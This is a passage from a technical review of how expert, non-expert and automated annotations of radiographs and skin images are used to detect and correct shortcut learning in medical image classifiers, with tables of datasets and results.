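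Naming features is quicker than outlining them, so one person can label more images. In *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), one dermatologist labeled 3,886 skin images using 48 clinical terms, such as "plaque" and "ulcer". Other dermatologists checked samples of the labels.

| Collection | Annotators | Images | Readers per image | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 17 radiologists | 18,000 | 3 for training images, 5 for test images | Boxes |
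| PadChest-GR | 14 radiologists | 4,555, of which 3,099 abnormal | 2 for abnormal images, more if they disagreed | Boxes |
| SkinCon | 1 dermatologist | 3,886 | 1, with samples checked by others | Names of features |

Even with the quicker method, only 22 of the 48 terms in the larger part of SkinCon applied to at least 50 images, the number Daneshjou and colleagues used to find a concept direction in a network. The labels also don't show where a feature is in the image, so developers can't use them as masks for RRR or CDEP.

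When expert outlines exist, developers may keep them for testing. Saporta, Gui and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that attribution maps need rigorous investigation before hospitals adopt them, which requires expert marks to compare the maps with. In *MedicalPatchNet*, researchers trained a classifier on 223,414 CheXpert radiographs that a program had labeled. They used the expert outlines in the CheXlocalize collection only to check whether the classifier's maps highlighted the right place.

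### Obstacles that money doesn't remove

The radiologists who can outline a collapsed lung also read a hospital's daily scans. A thousand hours of annotation would take one radiologist more than half a working year. A hospital short of radiologists can't replace those hours simply by paying for them, so its patients may wait longer for their results. This may be one reason Luo and colleagues divided their images among ten radiologists and Rueckel and colleagues had supervised medical students draw some of their outlines.

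Privacy rules limit who can annotate medical images. Before releasing their images, Nguyen and colleagues deleted names, dates and other personal details from the files. They used a program to erase text from the radiographs and had ten people check the images one by one. Anyone who downloads the collection must agree not to share it or try to identify patients.

These precautions also affect research on shortcuts. Erasing text may help by removing a hospital's markers. But Nguyen and colleagues kept only the file details needed to process the images, so outsiders may not be able to find out which department an image came from or when it was taken. Badgeley and colleagues needed such records to show that their hip fracture model relied on hospital processes. PadChest's public reports are also heavily processed to protect patients, and Coelho de Castro and colleagues could retrieve the original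 text because their team included hospital staff.

Routine care produces huge numbers of reports, but radiologists write them for other doctors, who don't usually need abnormalities outlined on the image. Programs can easily extract yes-or-no labels from this text, though with errors. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the first version of the NIH collection had 108,948 images, but only 983 came with hand-drawn boxes. Eye tracking could recover some of the missing locations. In *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023) linked radiologists' gaze to the words they were dictating and used it to improve a network's localization without affecting its classification.

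Some findings have no useful outline. Coelho de Castro and colleagues told their radiologists not to draw a box that would cover more than half of the image, and 11.7% of the findings had no box. Many of these were diffuse conditions, such as overinflated lungs or thinning bones. The team also left out diagnoses such as pneumonia, which depend on information that isn't in the radiograph.

### Disagreement over location

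Experts also often disagree about which area to mark. In PadChest-GR, two radiologists both drew boxes for 5,242 findings, and the median intersection over union between them was 0.53. If the two boxes are the same size, this means each radiologist left out nearly a third of what the other marked. Some of this is only a difference in style, since one radiologist might draw several small boxes around scattered patches of disease and another a single large one.

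If a developer applies GradMask with one radiologist's boxes, the penalty discourages the network from using nearly a third of the area that the other radiologist considers diseased. If different radiologists mark different images, and a share q of them would include a given pixel, the average penalty on that pixel is 1 − q times the full penalty. A pixel that half of them would include therefore gets half the full penalty on average, although it may well show disease.

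Disagreement among experts over which pixels to mark does less harm in segmentation. With log-loss, the best prediction for a pixel is q, the probability that an expert marks it, so disputed areas get probabilities near 0.5 while the agreed center stays close to 1. Incomplete marks also do less harm when experts are marking distractors rather than disease, as Friedrich and colleagues found with half-marked squares. If an expert misses part of a distractor, that part goes unpenalized, but if they miss part of the disease, the model is penalized for using it.

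Choosing between two experts' marks can also introduce a bias. Coelho de Castro and colleagues used a series of rules to pick one official set of boxes for each finding. If at least 80% of one radiologist's marked area lay inside the other's, they chose the smaller area because they considered it more precise. If that didn't settle the choice, they preferred the senior radiologist's boxes, then the set with more boxes, then the set with the smaller total area. They decided the remaining 436 cases at random.

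Tight boxes are reasonable for a collection meant to show where findings are, but they may be a poor choice for an explanation penalty, because tight outlines of collapsed lungs made networks worse in experiments by Parmar and colleagues. A developer could instead penalize only the pixels that no radiologist marked. This is possible with PadChest-GR, which includes both radiologists' boxes, and with VinDr-CXR, which includes all three sets for its training images.

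Outlines of skin lesions are likely to differ most at the edge, where dermatologists look for signs of melanoma. Maron and colleagues replaced a program's outlines with a dermatologist's and found that a classifier can be very sensitive to such differences.

### Disagreement over what is there

Experts also disagree about whether a finding is present at all. Independent dermatologists agreed with SkinCon's labels 94% of the time, but much of that agreement could occur by chance. A typical image had only three or four of the 48 features. Two people who each ticked that many at random would agree on about 87% of the features, because both would leave most of them blank.

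*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the 94% counts all 48 features, kappa for SkinCon is about 0.54, which researchers usually call moderate. In another check, a dermatologist reviewed a sample of the existing labels and accepted 97.6% of them. Seeing the labels first makes agreement more likely, and reviewing only those labels can't reveal features that the original labeler missed.

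Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) used kappa to measure agreement between several sets of labels for the same NIH radiographs in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*. The original labels, which a program had extracted from reports, agreed at best moderately with three sets that experts had made by looking at the images. Agreement was slight or absent for pneumonia, emphysema, fluid in the lungs and several other findings.

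*Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* describes physicians checking public labels by eye. Three of them judged 65%, 75% and 84% of a sample of NIH labels to be correct. A radiologist checked 200 NIH images and 200 CheXpert images twice, and reportedly gave the same answer both times for 92% of the NIH images but only 56% of the CheXpert images. The 56% figure can't be right if both checks covered the same images. The radiologist judged 162 CheXpert labels correct the first time and 154 the second, so at least 116 of the 200, or 58%, received the same answer both times.

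Agreement can be much higher when several experts set the standard. *Confidence-Aware Severity Assessment of Lung Disease from Chest X-Rays* used the median of five radiologists' severity ratings as the reference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, another radiologist scored 0.78 against this reference, and two residents scored 0.72 and 0.73. But this method requires five radiologists to read every image.

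If two experts disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, one would outline an area of disease and the other would leave the mask empty. GradMask would penalize the network for using the healthy-looking lung around the outlined area if it were given the first mask, and for using anything in the image if it were given the second.

### Fewer outlines

Experts can save labor by outlining only some of the images and letting a neural network outline the rest. Saab and colleagues tested a semi-supervised method in which a first network learns from both outlined and unmarked images, then outlines the unmarked ones. Developers then train a final network on the experts' outlines and the first network's.

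With 600 training images, this method and a variant of it raised robust AUC by only two to four points, while simply training on 2,200 images raised it by nine. If half of the additional images showed a collapse, as in the smaller set, the clicks for the extra outlines would have cost about $1,000. Buying more outlines would have been the better choice unless their true cost was many times higher.

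### Chest drains labeled by non-experts

People without medical training can label some cues well, because recognizing a plastic tube is easier than diagnosing pneumonia. In a study by Cheplygina and colleagues, two of the researchers, who had no medical background, read guides on what tubes look like and then labeled 3,709 NIH radiographs of collapsed lungs. They worked independently, recorded how sure they were, and kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain.

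The team used these labels to train a network to detect drains. Its AUC was 0.92 on held-out images with non-expert labels and 0.90 on a separate set labeled by a radiologist. The small difference suggests that the network learned to detect what the radiologist would label as a drain. It doesn't show that the non-experts labeled difficult images accurately, because the training set excluded the images they were unsure about.

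On PadChest images, the non-experts agreed well with the existing labels for breathing tubes inserted through the neck (kappa 0.91) and chest drains (0.72), but only moderately for feeding tubes and breathing tubes inserted through the mouth. The existing labels were based on reports, and a program assigned most of them, so some of the disagreement may be due to tubes that the reports didn't mention.

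Cheplygina and colleagues warn against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm is better than another. Their annotators had studied the task closely, so paid workers on a crowdsourcing site might do worse. The labels record only whether a tube is present. That is enough to balance training data or choose images for a robust AUC test, but not to penalize the pixels that show the tube.

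Labels can also come almost entirely from programs. For *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), radiologists listed terms for chest drains, and a program searched for them in the reports of the MIMIC-CXR collection. The researchers trained a network on the results and used it to label drains in the NIH collection, which has no public reports. With these labels, they closely reproduced the gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found between patients with and without drains, so errors in the labels were evidently too small to hide it.

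### Automated cleaning

Developers can also remove some cues before training without asking anyone to mark them. Selby, González Solares and colleagues built AutoQC, a set of programs that erases text, crops borders and flags unsuitable images (*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, 2025). They developed and tested it with radiographs from 39 centers in seven countries. A radiologist in training labeled the images under a senior colleague's supervision.

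AutoQC completely removed the text from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had no text. It left some or all of the text in 2.7%. In about one image in 200, it mistook jewelry or metal on clothing for text and painted over part of the lungs. It was much worse at spotting poor-quality images, finding only 34.0% of them, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels.

Selby and colleagues tested whether cleaning helps by training networks to recognize frontal radiographs. A network trained on the original images became less accurate on images without the text, while networks trained without text performed well. This is good evidence that the first network had been using the text, but the team didn't test a disease classifier. Removing text would also leave many other signs of the hospital in place, if Zech and colleagues were right that most parts of an image are enough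 to identify the hospital.

AutoQC took about 17 seconds per image on a system with 100 processors. At that rate, 100,000 radiographs would take nearly three weeks, although no clinician would need to be present.

### Synthetic radiographs

Image generators can produce pairs of radiographs that show the same patient with and without a disease, which hospitals can't provide. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combined two existing programs so that a user could add a finding to a real radiograph by typing its name. A radiologist and a resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, 89% to 99% of the images showed the requested finding.

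The edits sometimes changed more than the requested finding. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images for which the researchers had requested fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those for most other conditions. The 92% figure makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. The enlarged hearts in the other images are a problem because the experiment is supposed to change one thing at a time.

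Cooke and colleagues used the edited images to show that existing classifiers treat one disease as a sign of others. For example, adding a lung mass raised one model's scores for every other finding tested. They then trained a network on real NIH images and edited copies, and compared it with a public model trained only on real NIH images.

| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
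|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

AUC rose for all six findings on NIH images and for five of six on PadChest, but most of the PadChest gains were small. The two networks also used different training and test splits of the NIH images, and their training may have differed in other ways. Training the same network with and without the edited images would give a fairer estimate of the images' value.

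The correction also created a new error. Each edited image gained only one finding, so the network learned to give a disease a lower score when another disease was present. The shortcuts in this study were other diseases, and Cooke and colleagues did not test whether edited images could stop a classifier from relying on chest drains or hospital markers.

### Labeling the cue instead of outlining it

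Some methods need only a yes-or-no label for the cue in each image, in addition to the diagnosis. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several of them. In most, a network reduces each image to four numbers, two for the disease (z₁) and two for the cue (z₂). The training loss is

½ × (disease loss + cue loss) + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

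D measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other. One version uses *distance correlation*, which is zero only if the pairs are statistically independent. Another, called MINE, trains an extra network to estimate their mutual information. If training succeeds, the pair used for the diagnosis contains no information about the cue.

A simpler method, *rebalancing*, keeps the loss unchanged and shows the network the uncommon combinations of cue and disease more often. If 95% of the training images follow the correlation, each exception has to appear 19 times as often as each of the other images to balance the two groups.

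In one experiment, Müller and Berens trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, with the patient's sex as the shortcut cue. In another, the task was to detect deposits called drusen in retinal scans, and the cue was a faint artificial filter over the whole image. The correlation between cue and disease was 95% in training and reversed in testing.

| Method | AUC, fluid around the lungs | AUC, drusen | Minutes to train on CheXpert |
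|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| MINE | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |

Rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the radiographs. The more complicated methods added another 0.01, which is well within the variation between runs, but they removed more information about the cue. A simple classifier could still tell the patient's sex from z₁ in 67% of cases after rebalancing alone, compared with 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. On the retinal scans, the combination also had a higher average AUC and varied much less between runs.

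These results are encouraging because an annotator couldn't have outlined either cue. But Müller and Berens corrected one known cue at a time, and they acknowledge that a network may switch to another.

Rebalancing also needs some images that break the correlation, so on its own it couldn't correct for the colored patches in the ISIC archive, which appear only beside benign lesions.
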